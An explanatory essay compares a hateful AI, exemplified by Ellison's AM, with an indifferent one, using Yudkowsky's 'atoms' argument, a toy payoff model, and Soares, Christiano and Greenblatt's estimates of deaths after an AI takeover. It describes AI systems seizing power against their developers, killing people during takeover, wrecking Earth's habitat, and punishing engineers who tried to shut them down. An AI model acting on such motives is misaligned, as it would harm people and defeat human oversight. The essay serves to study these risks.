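# Hateful and indifferent AI: what each would mean for human survivors and which early signs each would give

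## A machine that hates and a machine that does not care

People who imagine artificial intelligence (AI) ending badly for humanity tend to picture either a machine that hates people and wants to hurt them, or one that has no feelings about people and destroys them because it has other plans for the world they live in. The hateful machine comes mostly from fiction. Researchers who worry about AI have mostly warned about the indifferent one, often as a correction to the fiction.

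A hateful AI, as defined here, wants people to be harmed as an end in itself. The term covers motives such as spite, sadism, vengefulness and a bare wish that people did not exist. An indifferent AI neither values nor opposes human welfare and survival as ends in themselves. It may still pursue other goals with great energy, and the danger to people comes from that pursuit.

People facing either machine would ask much the same questions: who would die, who would survive and in what condition, whether the machine was trying to harm people or harming them while pursuing something else, and whether an observer could have told beforehand which kind of machine it was.

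### Ellison's story as a forecast

The best-known hateful machine is AM, from "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a short story that the American writer Harlan Ellison published in March 1967. In the story, the United States, the Soviet Union and China fight a third world war so large that each builds an underground supercomputer, an Allied Mastercomputer, to run its side. The American computer becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and calls itself AM. It kills nearly everyone in a nuclear holocaust but keeps five people alive: Ellen, Benny, Gorrister, Nimdok and the narrator, Ted. AM has tortured them for 109 years by the time of the main events, according to EBSCO's reference entry on Ellison's collection of the same name.

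AM works throughout those years to keep its captives alive and suffering. It has stopped them from dying of old age, prevents them from killing themselves, and keeps them half-starved on food they can barely eat. It has also changed each of them in a different way. Benny, once a handsome and brilliant scientist, now has the body of an ape, and Gorrister, once an idealist, no longer cares about anything. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that its complex holds 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" engraved on every nanoangstrom of them would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels for humans.

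At the end of the story, the five walk a hundred miles to some ice caves in search of canned food, but when they find the cans they have nothing to open them with. Benny attacks Gorrister and starts to eat his face, and Ted realises that AM can block suicide but cannot stop its captives from killing one another. According to the LitCharts study guide to *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, Ted stabs Benny and Gorrister, Ellen stabs Nimdok, and Ted then kills Ellen, which leaves him alone with the machine. AM cannot revive the dead, and in its fury it turns Ted into a soft, slow, mouthless creature that can no longer harm itself. It also distorts his sense of time so that his punishment, which has already lasted several hundred years, feels even longer.

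If the story is read as a forecast of life under a hateful AI, almost everyone dies at the start. Only five people survive out of billions, so any given person had less than one chance in a hundred million of being among them. The machine keeps the survivors alive far beyond a natural lifespan so that it can make them suffer, and it tailors the suffering to each of them. Death would end that suffering, so the machine guards against it and punishes the man who frees the others by killing them.

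The prediction that killing its captives would deprive a hateful AI of victims is also doubtful. The killings in the cave hurt AM only because its supply of victims is fixed. AM cannot bring back the dead, and Ellison's ending works only if it also cannot make new people, since it could otherwise replace the four who die. Yet AM can halt ageing, turn a man into jelly and change how fast time seems to pass for him. An AI with such command of human biology might well be able to make new people, in which case killing the captives would free them without ending the torment of others.

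The story is also vague about why AM hates. It is told entirely by Ted, a narrator with what EBSCO calls "extreme paranoia". At one point Ted says that all machines have always had an innate loathing for their builders. Later he decides that AM rages because people gave it vast knowledge but no way to move or create. In a 2013 interview, Ellison leaned towards the second explanation and compared AM to an unloved child who wants revenge. This matters for forecasting because a machine with an inborn loathing would hate people without provocation, while one with a grievance might not have hated them if they had treated it differently.

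Susana Martinez-Conde, the neuroscientist who wrote the Scientific American piece, found AM's motive the most difficult point in the story. She observed that people seek pleasure and avoid pain, but that it is unclear where a machine's emotions would come from if nobody programmed them in. A conscious machine without emotions might not "feel like" doing anything. This is a reasonable doubt about whether AM could exist. The inert machine it describes is a third kind, distinct from the indifferent AI, which has goals and acts on them.

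### Yudkowsky's sentence

The standard statement of the view that AI would be indifferent to humans comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, in the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI feels neither hatred nor love for people, but that their bodies consist of atoms "which it can use for something else". The sentence already appears in a draft dated 31 August 2006, from his time at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

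People usually quote the sentence about atoms by itself, but in the chapter it closes a story about speed. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that runs about a million times faster than a human one and looks for the fastest way to act on the physical world at its own pace. His candidate is molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things from atoms and can copy itself. He guesses that the AI might have it about a week after learning to predict how proteins fold, and he openly says he made the scenario up. An AI with such tools could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal, without needing robot armies or blackmail. The rearrangement would kill people unless the AI chose it with some regard for what happens to them.

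For the sentence to hold, the machine must have enormous power and a goal that more matter would serve, as well as being indifferent. A chess program is indifferent to its opponent but hurts nobody, because it can only move pieces. Yudkowsky defended the assumption of near-absolute power as conservative engineering. He held that if a design would harm people given unlimited power, the design is wrong whether or not it ever gets that power. That makes sense as a rule for builders, but it doesn't show how much power an actual AI will have.

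The chapter also explains why people imagine a hateful machine. Yudkowsky's draft (2006) opens with anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting humanlike traits in things that are not human. His example is Agent Smith, the supposed artificial intelligence in the 1999 film *The Matrix*, who is cool and blank at first but later, while interrogating a prisoner, shows his disgust at humanity with a recognisably human expression. Yudkowsky attributes the habit to evolution. Every powerful intelligence our ancestors met was another person, so putting themselves in the other's place was a good way to predict it.

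He backed this with a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Their subjects firmly stated that God could be in many places and attend to many events at once. They were then given stories in which, for example, God saves people from drowning, and were asked to answer questions about the stories or retell them. In their responses, they slipped into treating God as being in one place and doing one thing after another. A second group read otherwise identical stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, though less strongly. The study concerned attention and location, and did not test whether people expect computers to be angry. But it makes it plausible that someone can sincerely believe an AI is nothing like a person and still picture it behaving like one.

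Yudkowsky argued more broadly that "artificial intelligence" covers an immense range of possible minds, of which human minds are a tiny part. He wrote that two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a human has with a petunia. That we would feel hatred in a machine's place is therefore a bad reason to expect the machine to feel it. But so large a range presumably includes some hateful machines too.

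Later writers have continued to use the sentence. In an exchange that the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) published, Yudkowsky restated it using a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI does not hate anyone, but it could make paperclips from the atoms in a human body, so it would end up with fewer paperclips for each person it left alive. Caplan, who was arguing against him, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

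Nate Soares quotes the line about atoms for a different purpose in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Yudkowsky, writing in 2006 against a background of films about resentful machines, was countering the belief that a dangerous AI must hate us. Soares was answering people who had already dropped that belief and took comfort in the thought that an AI with nothing against us might leave us alone. He used the line to argue that an AI could be indifferent to us and still kill us.

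### Ends and means

Both pictures depend on a distinction between an instrumental preference, which is a wish for something only because it helps to get something else, and a terminal preference, which is a wish for something in itself. Suppose a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister. Her wish for the ticket is instrumental, and her wish for the visit is terminal. If her sister calls to say that she is driving over instead, the woman has no more use for the ticket, but she wants to see her sister as much as before.

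Offering an agent another route to its goal would remove an instrumental preference but not a terminal one. The paperclip maximizer has no terminal preference about people, but it may have a strong instrumental preference for their deaths. That preference would weaken if killing them became more trouble than their atoms were worth. AM would not respond to such an offer, because its torture of people serves no further goal.

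Either a hateful or an indifferent AI might keep people alive. AM does not value its captives' lives in themselves, but keeps them alive because dead people cannot suffer. An indifferent AI could also keep people alive if they were useful to it. The existence of survivors therefore does not show which kind of machine is in charge unless one also knows why it keeps them alive.

### What a takeover assumes

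Both scenarios begin after an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize effectively all power against the intentions of their developers. For this to happen, the systems must be capable enough to overcome everyone who would resist, they must have some goal that power serves, and safeguards must have failed. A takeover in this sense could involve one system or many acting together, could take a week or decades, and need not kill anyone.

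AM meets the definition because it absorbed its two rivals and defeated its makers, although the scene in the ice caves shows that even AM does not control everything. The machine in Yudkowsky's week-long scenario meets it more completely. The difference between hatred and indifference is easier to see if we assume that the machine can do roughly what it likes, because a weak machine of either kind would mostly do whatever it could without being stopped.

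This comparison covers what would follow if a hateful AI took over and what would follow if an indifferent one did. It does not address which is more likely or whether either will ever exist. Soares limited his own argument in the same way. When commenters objected that an AI might care about people a little, he replied that his post covered only an AI that does not care at all. He conceded that the conclusion that people will probably die needs a further argument that AI is unlikely to care about them, which he had not tried to make there.

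Another commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated what would happen if an AI with the wrong goals took over. The commenter put the chance that it kills more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent and, if it does, the chance that it kills everyone at two in three. Together, these give a one in three chance that nobody survives and a one in six chance that nearly everybody dies but some remain. The commenter called the figures extremely rough and later thought both outcomes notably less likely. The figures don't estimate how likely a takeover is. The one-in-six case matches the death toll in Ellison's story even though the estimate doesn't assume hatred, so the number of deaths would be poor evidence of motive.

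### The usual short version

In the usual short comparison, an indifferent AI kills people quickly and puts the resources to other use, while a hateful AI keeps people alive to torment them. On this view, indifference is the milder fate because the suffering ends.

The most famous example of a hateful AI doesn't fit well with the claim that a hateful AI would keep people alive to torment them, while an indifferent one would kill them early. AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", hated all of humanity, but it killed almost everyone in a nuclear war and kept only five people alive to torment.

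## What indifference, spite, sadism and the wish to eliminate each mean

It is hard to explain both AM's killings and its torture with a single motive. An AI that wanted people gone would have had no reason to spare anyone, and one that wanted people to suffer would have lost nearly all its potential victims by killing them. In ordinary English, both AIs hate us, so the word "hate" is too vague to predict what an AI would do.

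### Aristotle on anger and hatred

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, a handbook for public speakers from the fourth century BC, separates the wish to make people suffer from the wish to eliminate them, and calls only the second hatred. The angry man wants the people who offended him to suffer in return and to feel it, while the hater wants his victims to "cease to exist" and does not mind whether they feel anything.

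Aristotle defines anger as a wish for revenge after an undeserved slight to oneself or one's friends. It is always directed at a particular person, such as Cleon, and never at "man" in general. Hatred needs no offence, since we can hate people merely for what we take their character to be, and it can extend to whole classes of people, such as thieves or informers. Time cures anger but not hatred, and an angry man may come to pity the offender, which a hater never wishes to do. Aristotle adds that the greatest evils, injustice and folly, are the ones people feel least. So a hater can do someone great harm without causing him pain.

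In Aristotle's terms, AM's treatment of the captives is closer to anger than to hatred. It wants them to feel what it does to them, and it is furious when four of them die. Ellison's comparison of AM to an unloved child also suggests anger. But AM rages at humanity as a class, and more than a century has not calmed it, both of which Aristotle would take as marks of hatred. Aristotle's hater also wants the people he hates to cease to exist, which is what happened to the billions who died in the war.

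Aristotle ends the chapter by telling speakers that they can attribute an act to whichever motive they prefer when people dispute whether it came from anger or hatred. The advice is cynical, but it works because many acts, such as killing, fit both motives. A century of torture, however, fits only the wish for someone to suffer.

### What psychologists mean by hate

*Why We Hate* (Fischer, Halperin and colleagues, 2018) sorts hostile emotions by their goals. Anger aims to change the other person's behaviour, contempt to exclude him, and revenge to even out the suffering and to deter. Hate aims to eliminate or destroy its target. The hater believes that the target is malicious by nature, so nothing the target does could make amends. Revenge in this sense is the closest of the four to what Aristotle called anger.

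However, "eliminate" has a very broad meaning in this account. It includes humiliating people, shutting them out, killing them and even torturing them, and the wish to eliminate may come with a wish to see the wrongdoer suffer. In one example, the best way to eliminate a hated parent is to ignore the parent completely. An AI that cut off all contact with us could therefore count as hating us while harming hardly anyone.

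The wish to eliminate, as used here, means wanting the hated people not to exist, as an end in itself, whether or not they suffer. *I hate you. On hatred and its paradigmatic forms* (2021), a philosophical paper, takes a similar view, holding that hatred in its simpler form includes a desire for a particular individual to be annihilated. An AI could have the same desire about everyone at once.

The evidence behind the psychological account is fairly limited. Fischer and colleagues say that psychologists have done little in-depth empirical work on hate, partly because people will not admit to it. In a 2008 study, Halperin asked 40 Israelis to recall an event in which they had felt hatred, and all 40 said they never had. Some then described wanting to drop a bomb on a large Palestinian city, or to do anything to annihilate the Palestinians. The account is more useful for listing what a hater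 might want than for measuring how often people want those things.

Sell, Scrivner and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Neutralization Theory of Hatred* that hatred evolved to deal with individuals whose existence did the hater more harm than good. They describe the hater as putting a negative weight on the other person's welfare, so that harm to that person counts as a benefit to the hater. This puts care, indifference and hatred on a single scale, with a positive weight for care, zero for indifference and a negative weight for hatred. They say several things can end hatred, including a change of alliances that turns the enemy into an ally, so human hatred may be less permanent than Aristotle thought.

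Putting a negative weight on someone's welfare differs from wishing he did not exist, although the two mostly lead people to behave the same way. A person who hates a rival can avoid him, weaken him or perhaps kill him, but rarely has the power to do anything worse. An AI that had taken over would have that power. If a life of torment is worse than no life, an AI that put a negative weight on our welfare would prefer to keep us alive in torment, while an AI that wished to eliminate us would want no humans left.

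### Spite and sadism

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if it has a terminal preference for frustrating what other agents want, at least under some conditions. The paper comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems and with very large amounts of suffering.

Generalized spite is directed at other agents as such, vengefulness at agents who the spiteful agent believes have wronged it or broken some norm, and group-specific spite at members of a particular group. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, generalized spite is rare in humans and vengefulness is ubiquitous, while spite towards outsiders seems to have played a large role in historical genocides and war crimes.

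Ted gives two explanations for AM's rage: an inborn loathing, which would count as group-specific spite, and a grievance, which would count as vengefulness. An AI with group-specific spite towards humans would not be hostile to other AI systems, but nothing a human did would exempt them from its spite. A vengeful AI might leave alone anyone who had not wronged it.

Aristotle's concept of spite was almost the same. He described it as thwarting another man's wishes, "not to get something yourself but to prevent his getting it". He classed it as a way of slighting people, which we do only to those we think unimportant. The modern definition doesn't require the spiteful party to think this of its target, so an AI could be spiteful towards people it took very seriously.

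Sadism is a terminal preference for others to suffer, at least under some conditions. Someone who believes that a murderer deserves to suffer, and works to bring that about, is sadistic in this sense even if he gets no pleasure from it. Causing suffering isn't enough to make someone sadistic. A landlord who evicts a family in winter to raise the rent may be callous, but he isn't sadistic, because he would be just as satisfied if the family had left cheerfully the week before.

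Spite and sadism usually go together because people usually suffer when someone thwarts them, but an AI could thwart someone without causing any suffering. Suppose a composer spends her last years on a symphony and wants above all for people to hear it. She gives the only copy to an AI, which promises to have it performed, and she dies happy. The AI then burns the score. Nobody else knew the piece existed, so nobody misses it. A spiteful AI could count this as a success because it frustrated what the composer wanted most, but a sadistic one would gain nothing from it because nobody suffered.

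The opposite case is a monk who wants to suffer as a penance. A sadistic AI would willingly make him suffer, even though that is what he wants, while a spiteful AI would frustrate him more by making him comfortable.

A spiteful AI could keep people comfortable and ignorant while it secretly destroyed everything they hoped for. If asked, they would say they were happy. A sadistic AI would get no satisfaction from people in that condition.

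### Three fates and four motives

A small model helps to show what each motive predicts. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose an AI has taken over and must choose whether people flourish, die or live in torment. Keeping them alive costs it one billionth of its resources, whether they flourish or not, and killing them costs nothing. How much it would really cost to spare people is a separate question, and one billionth just stands for something very small. The AI's payoff is

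payoff = 1 − c + s × v

The 1 is the AI's payoff if it spends everything on its other goals. The term c is the share of that payoff the AI gives up, which is one billionth if people live and zero if they die. The stake s is how much the AI cares about people's fate as an end in itself, as a share of the same payoff. The score v runs from 1 for the fate the AI likes best to −1 for the fate it likes least, with death at 0.

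Suppose the stake is one hundred-millionth, or ten billionths. An AI that cares slightly about people gains ten billionths if they flourish and gives up one billionth to keep them alive, so it ends up nine billionths better off than if it killed them. If it tormented them, it would lose ten billionths and still give up one to keep them alive, leaving it eleven billionths worse off than if it killed them. A sadistic AI would instead end up nine billionths ahead if it tormented people and eleven behind if they flourished. An exactly indifferent AI has a stake of zero, so survivors matter to it only because it would give up one billionth to keep them alive. For an AI that wishes to eliminate people, they score −1 if they are alive, whatever their condition.

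The table gives each payoff in billionths, compared with killing everyone.

| The AI's motive | People flourish | People die | People live in torment | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight care | +9 | 0 | −11 | Flourishing |
| Exact indifference | −1 | 0 | −1 | Death |
| Sadism | −11 | 0 | +9 | Torment |
| Wish to eliminate | −11 | 0 | −11 | Death |

So a stake of one hundred-millionth is enough for the AI to keep people alive whether it wishes them well or ill, though it would treat them differently in each case. They survive because the AI values their fate more than the resources needed to keep them alive. If the stake were one ten-billionth, it would value those resources more, and a faintly kind AI and a faintly sadistic one would both kill everyone, as an indifferent one would.

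Suppose an observer learns only that an AI has taken over and that people are still alive. In the model, their survival rules out exact indifference, but it doesn't show whether the AI cares about people or is sadistic, because either motive would have led it to keep them alive. If the observer thought beforehand that slight care was ten times as likely as sadism, he should still think so. To learn more, he would have to find out how the survivors live.

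In a real case the inference would be weaker, because an indifferent AI may have a use for people. Suppose human work brings the AI five billionths. The indifferent AI now keeps people alive, because it gains four billionths by doing so. The AI with the wish to eliminate would still be six billionths worse off with people around, so it kills them anyway. The two motives therefore lead to different actions when people are useful, though they lead to the same action when people are useless. The actions may also differ when killing takes a lot of effort. An indifferent AI would leave a small group in hiding if finding them took more resources than they used up, whereas an AI that wanted them gone might search anyway.

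The assumption that flourishing and torment use the same resources also matters a good deal. People who flourish might need far more space and freedom than prisoners do. If flourishing used twenty billionths and torment still used one, the slightly caring AI would lose ten billionths by letting people flourish. It would choose death from the three fates on offer, while the sadistic AI would still keep prisoners, so survivors would be a bad sign. Torment could also be the one that needed more resources, since AM has to stop its captives from ageing and from killing themselves, which presumably takes some effort.

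Spite has no row in the table because the definition doesn't settle how a spiteful AI would rank death against torment. Death frustrates nearly everything a person wants, and in the model killing takes none of the AI's resources. An AI that still counts the wishes of dead people may be content to kill everyone, but one that counts only the wishes of living people needs to keep some alive so it can go on thwarting them.

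A real AI might not add things up this way. If it always put its main goal first and used people's fate only to break ties, it would never use even a billionth of its resources to keep them alive, and it would kill them whether it was fond of them or hated them.

### An AI that punishes only those who wronged it

Suppose an AI takes over and harms only the engineers who once tried to shut it down, while everyone else lives as before. Whether this AI is hateful depends on why it punishes the engineers. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes vengefulness, which means valuing harm to the offender in itself, from punishing for instrumental reasons such as deterrence.

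A vengeful AI would want to hurt the last remaining engineer as much as ever, even if he could never threaten it again and nobody else would ever learn what happened to him. An AI that punished only to deter others would seem to have no reason to hurt him.

This test isn't perfect. An AI might have committed itself in advance to punish every offender, because a threat without exceptions deters best. It would then punish the last engineer too, without wanting to harm him as an end in itself.

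People often act like the vengeful AI but explain themselves like the one that punishes to deter. The Center quotes a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which found that people cite deterrence when asked to justify revenge. But when they decide how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent another one. In economic games, players take revenge even on partners they know they will never meet again. So an AI's explanation of why it punishes might be weak evidence of its motive, particularly if it learned to explain itself from people.

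A vengeful AI is hateful towards the engineers but could be indifferent or even kind towards everyone else. The definitions allow this because spite and sadism need to hold only under some conditions. The AI is spiteful if it wants the engineers' plans to fail, and sadistic if it wants the engineers to be in pain.

The definitions leave open when the punishment would stop. Aristotle observed that people grow calm with time, once they have convicted the offender, or after they take their anger out on somebody else. The Athenians, for example, were angrier with Ergophilus than with Callisthenes, but they acquitted Ergophilus because they had condemned Callisthenes to death the day before. An AI that wanted only to even out the suffering would eventually let the engineers go. AM shows no sign of such a limit. Who would be punished also depends on whom the AI blamed. If it held all of humanity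 responsible for building it, everyone would be in the engineers' position.

### An AI that wants submission but not pain

The other hard case is an AI that wants people to obey it as an end in itself and does not care whether they suffer. It is not sadistic, because it would be satisfied if people obeyed it happily. It also does not wish to eliminate people, because they must be alive to obey it.

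Whether the AI is spiteful depends on what it means by submission. Suppose someone sincerely wants to do whatever the AI tells him. If the AI is as pleased with him as with anyone else, it has no terminal preference for frustrating people. If it finds him worthless and wants only people who would rather be free, it is spiteful, because it values breaking their will. If it wants people to feel humiliated, it is sadistic, because humiliation is a kind of suffering. Aristotle calls this last motive insolence, which means shaming people for the pleasure of feeling superior to them.

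The AI that wants obedience but is content with volunteers is indifferent by the definition used here, though it fits the category badly because its goal is entirely about people. It gives human welfare no weight and keeps people alive only because it needs someone to obey it. Even if subjection harms people who welcome it, this AI would not be hateful, because it would not want their subjection for the sake of that harm.

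This case also makes human survival weaker evidence against indifference. In the three-fates model, the indifferent AI had no goal that involved people, so their survival suggested that the AI was not indifferent. An AI that wants obedience would keep people alive while giving their welfare no weight. It would choose between ways of making them obey only by which were more reliable or took fewer resources. It might keep them comfortable, frighten them or drug them, and it would switch methods if that got it more obedience.

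## Who survives an indifferent AI

An AI that wants obedience has a lasting reason to keep people alive, but most other goals would give it no such reason. To an AI that wants paperclips or mathematical proofs, people are either useful or in the way, and their survival depends on what else it could do with the energy, matter and time needed to keep them alive.

### Why complete indifference would be fatal

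In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares argued that an AI with no regard for sentient life would destroy all of it. His first reason was that living things store energy the AI could use. He recalled that burning a square metre of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he had not redone the calculation for years. More energy early on would let an AI think faster or launch space probes sooner. The universe's expansion keeps putting more galaxies out of reach, so an AI that started earlier could reach more of them.

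Soares argued that an indifferent AI able to mine asteroids would still consume Earth's living things, as long as it got more energy from them than it spent on collecting it. The rest of the solar system holds far more energy, but the AI can take both. People also depend on the sun, so if the AI surrounds it with collectors (a Dyson sphere) or takes it apart, Earth freezes and everyone dies, even if the AI never touches them.

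Soares also thought that people would be a danger to the AI. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. The AI could try to watch everyone, but he expected it to find killing people easier than running a surveillance system that clever people were trying to evade. One commenter answered that several superintelligent guards for each human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans. That may be right, but a completely indifferent AI would guard people only if killing them were harder or riskier.

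Being useful might not protect people from an indifferent AI. Soares illustrated this with cows and horses. One big reason people keep cows is that nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful. Horses were useful too, but their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. A sufficiently capable AI could turn the matter in a human body into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needs no payment. Horses that are no longer economically useful survive because some people like them, but an indifferent AI would have no such fondness for people.

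The point about the sun seems the hardest to answer. If the planet freezes, it hardly matters whether human bodies are worth burning or whether people could build a rival. But the point, like Yudkowsky's line about atoms, depends on the AI having enormous power and a goal that more resources would serve.

### How people would die, and how quickly

An indifferent AI might kill people while taking over, ruin the environment survivors need, or use people's bodies and the planet as raw material.

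During a takeover the AI is not yet secure, and killing people may be the easiest way to win. Replying to Soares in the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a fairly weak AI might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out its threats. Killing people might also be its only way to be sure they were harmless. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts along the way could also kill many people, particularly if there are many rogue AIs and one of them would benefit from a pandemic.

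Deaths of this sort would resemble those in wars and epidemics. A missile can kill instantly, an engineered disease might take days, and the famine after a nuclear exchange could last for months or years. The AI would want resistance to end quickly, but it would have no reason to care how long any one victim took to die.

Once the AI was in control, its industry would be the main danger. Christiano considered the by-products of rapid industrialisation a more plausible cause of human deaths than a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might boil off the oceans to cool its computers (*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Death from a ruined habitat would probably be slow. Harvests would fail before most places became too hot or too cold to survive in, so many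 people would starve. People with supplies and shelter might outlast the others by months or years.

People might die quickest if the AI took them apart for their atoms with the fast molecular machinery that Yudkowsky imagined in 2006. But the AI would have to reach them before they died of hunger or cold.

An indifferent AI might kill people slowly, because it would have no wish to prolong or shorten their deaths. People who briefly compare it with a hateful AI usually assume it would kill quickly. But if the fastest way to expand its industry happened to starve people over two years, it would still expand that way.

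### The price of sparing people

Christiano's first complaint was that Soares had not estimated how much an AI would gain by killing people. Christiano guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. He thought that keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay the AI, by closer to a month than a year, and that a month's delay would barely reduce the resources it could eventually reach.

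Burning the biosphere would add very little to the energy available to an AI that had harnessed the sun, though an AI still confined to Earth might want that energy badly. By Soares's own figure, living matter holds ten days' worth of sunlight per square metre. If that is right and the ratio holds across the planet, burning every living thing would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the sun in ten days. According to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so the sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second.

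Christiano argued that when sparing people takes so few resources, even a tiny preference for or against their survival outweighs the gain from killing them. He calculated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would happily spend far more on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought that an AI could easily come to care a little, one way or the other, about the civilisation that created it, and that Soares had skipped the most important question.

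Christiano still put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at around 50 percent. He thought the most likely cause was war between powerful AIs. A single AI in full control would gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but when an AI is racing a rival, those days might decide which of them gets most of the resources. The racing AI might therefore wreck the human habitat even if it mildly preferred people to live. He thought pure indifference was a less likely cause of death than war, killings by weak AIs during a takeover, or AIs with awkward preferences, such as wanting to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

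In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that keeping people alive would take an AI little energy, but they argue that this would not save anyone. They calculate that 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts to stay alive, at 100 watts each, which is roughly one part in 500 trillion of the sun's output. An AI would still use that power for something else unless it cared more about human survival, or its consequences, than about any other use of the power. They point out that most people do not give the nearest anthill the small amount of sugar that would keep it well fed.

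They also argue that keeping Earth lit would require more from the AI than 800 gigawatts. The AI would have to leave a gap in its collectors that followed Earth around the sun, which would be awkward because anything orbiting closer to the sun naturally moves faster than Earth does. It would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from Earth to avoid overheating it. They think this is probably possible but would take effort.

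Soares reminded his commenters that he was writing only about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He and Christiano barely disagree about that case, because Christiano's argument applies only to an AI that cares about humans at least a tiny amount.

### A facsimile of humanity

Soares also doubted that slight care would save people alive now. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved version of them, which he called a facsimile. He did not count that as survival. He compared the AI to people who want to preserve nature. If they could remake nature completely, they might well remove the suffering of wild animals and adjust the rest to their taste, and the result would no longer be the nature they set out to preserve.

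In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that, among its millions of preferences, slightly wants free people to get what they want, and sets aside a billionth of the universe for this. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might copy everyone's brain into a computer and leave the copies alone, in which case the first one to master the system could rule the others until the stars died. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and don't expect an AI to care even this much.

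The examples show that "the AI cares a little" is too vague for us to predict who would survive. They are less convincing as a reason to expect the worst. An AI clever enough to redesign humanity would presumably understand that people don't want to be redesigned. Whether it minded would depend on whether it cared about people's own wishes or only about there being people of some kind. Neither side can say which is more likely.

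### How Greenblatt reaches 50 percent

Greenblatt's estimate of deaths after a takeover is probably the most detailed public one. In the Redwood Research notes, he guesses that about half of the people now living would die, on average across the ways a takeover could go, and that the chance of extinction is about 25 percent.

His definitions affect both figures. He counts a person as dead if the AI changes them against their will into someone very different, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of it. The same goes for anyone whose brain the AI scans and runs on a computer (an "upload"), unless that person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection. Extinction means that everyone is dead in this sense within 300 years because of the takeover.

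He starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AI had no motive to keep people alive. Keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach, and says this might be closer to a trillionth if it kept people only as uploads.

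Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough, so the chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough is roughly 70 percent. He also gives perhaps a 30 percent chance of a large motive, one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which lowers the chance of failure from 20 to about 15 percent. The possibility that the AI does not want to expand quickly improves the odds of survival a little more. He ends up with a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a high fraction of people, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. On average, he expects it to kill about 30 percent of people.

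A small motive to keep humans alive could fail for several reasons. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large sacrifice, or it might be racing other AIs. It might also never act on the motive. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job of tiny tasks that need few resources and are unrelated to their main work, although he thinks an AI running a huge industrial expansion might manage better.

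He also counts deaths from the takeover itself. If industry does not wipe everyone out, he expects the takeover to kill about 25 percent of people on average, with a 5 percent chance of extinction. He adds a smaller allowance for AIs that actively want people dead. In total, he estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction and, in the other 75 percent of cases, expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore roughly half of humanity, with 25 percent from the extinction cases and about 26 percent from the rest.

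The 50 percent figure covers takeovers by AIs of every kind, and most of the survivors live because the AI has some reason to keep them alive, so it isn't a forecast for an indifferent AI. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that everyone would die if the AI neither cared about humans nor received anything from others in exchange for keeping them alive.

An indifferent AI, one that gives people no weight, could still keep them alive if somebody rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt's 85 percent includes such cases. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from trade and how much from the AI's own kindness, he guessed 60 percent trade and 40 percent kindness, but said he didn't really know. So a large part of the survival in his estimate may occur under an indifferent AI.

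The calculation depends on that 85 percent, and others put it far lower. A reader who replied to the Redwood Research notes put the chance of the AI having even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 percent. This reader gave about 1 percent to preferences left over from training, 1 percent to trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 percent to aliens. Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to perhaps 35 percent.

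These numbers are judgements, since nobody has observed an AI takeover and no experiment has measured how often a powerful AI would use a billionth of its resources for something it barely wants. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which guess matters most.

### Slight care and a slight share

One objection to Greenblatt and Christiano is that caring slightly about people need not mean giving them a slight share of everything. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy of a hundred billion stars. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, unless they want variety, rather than putting 1 percent of it toward apples.

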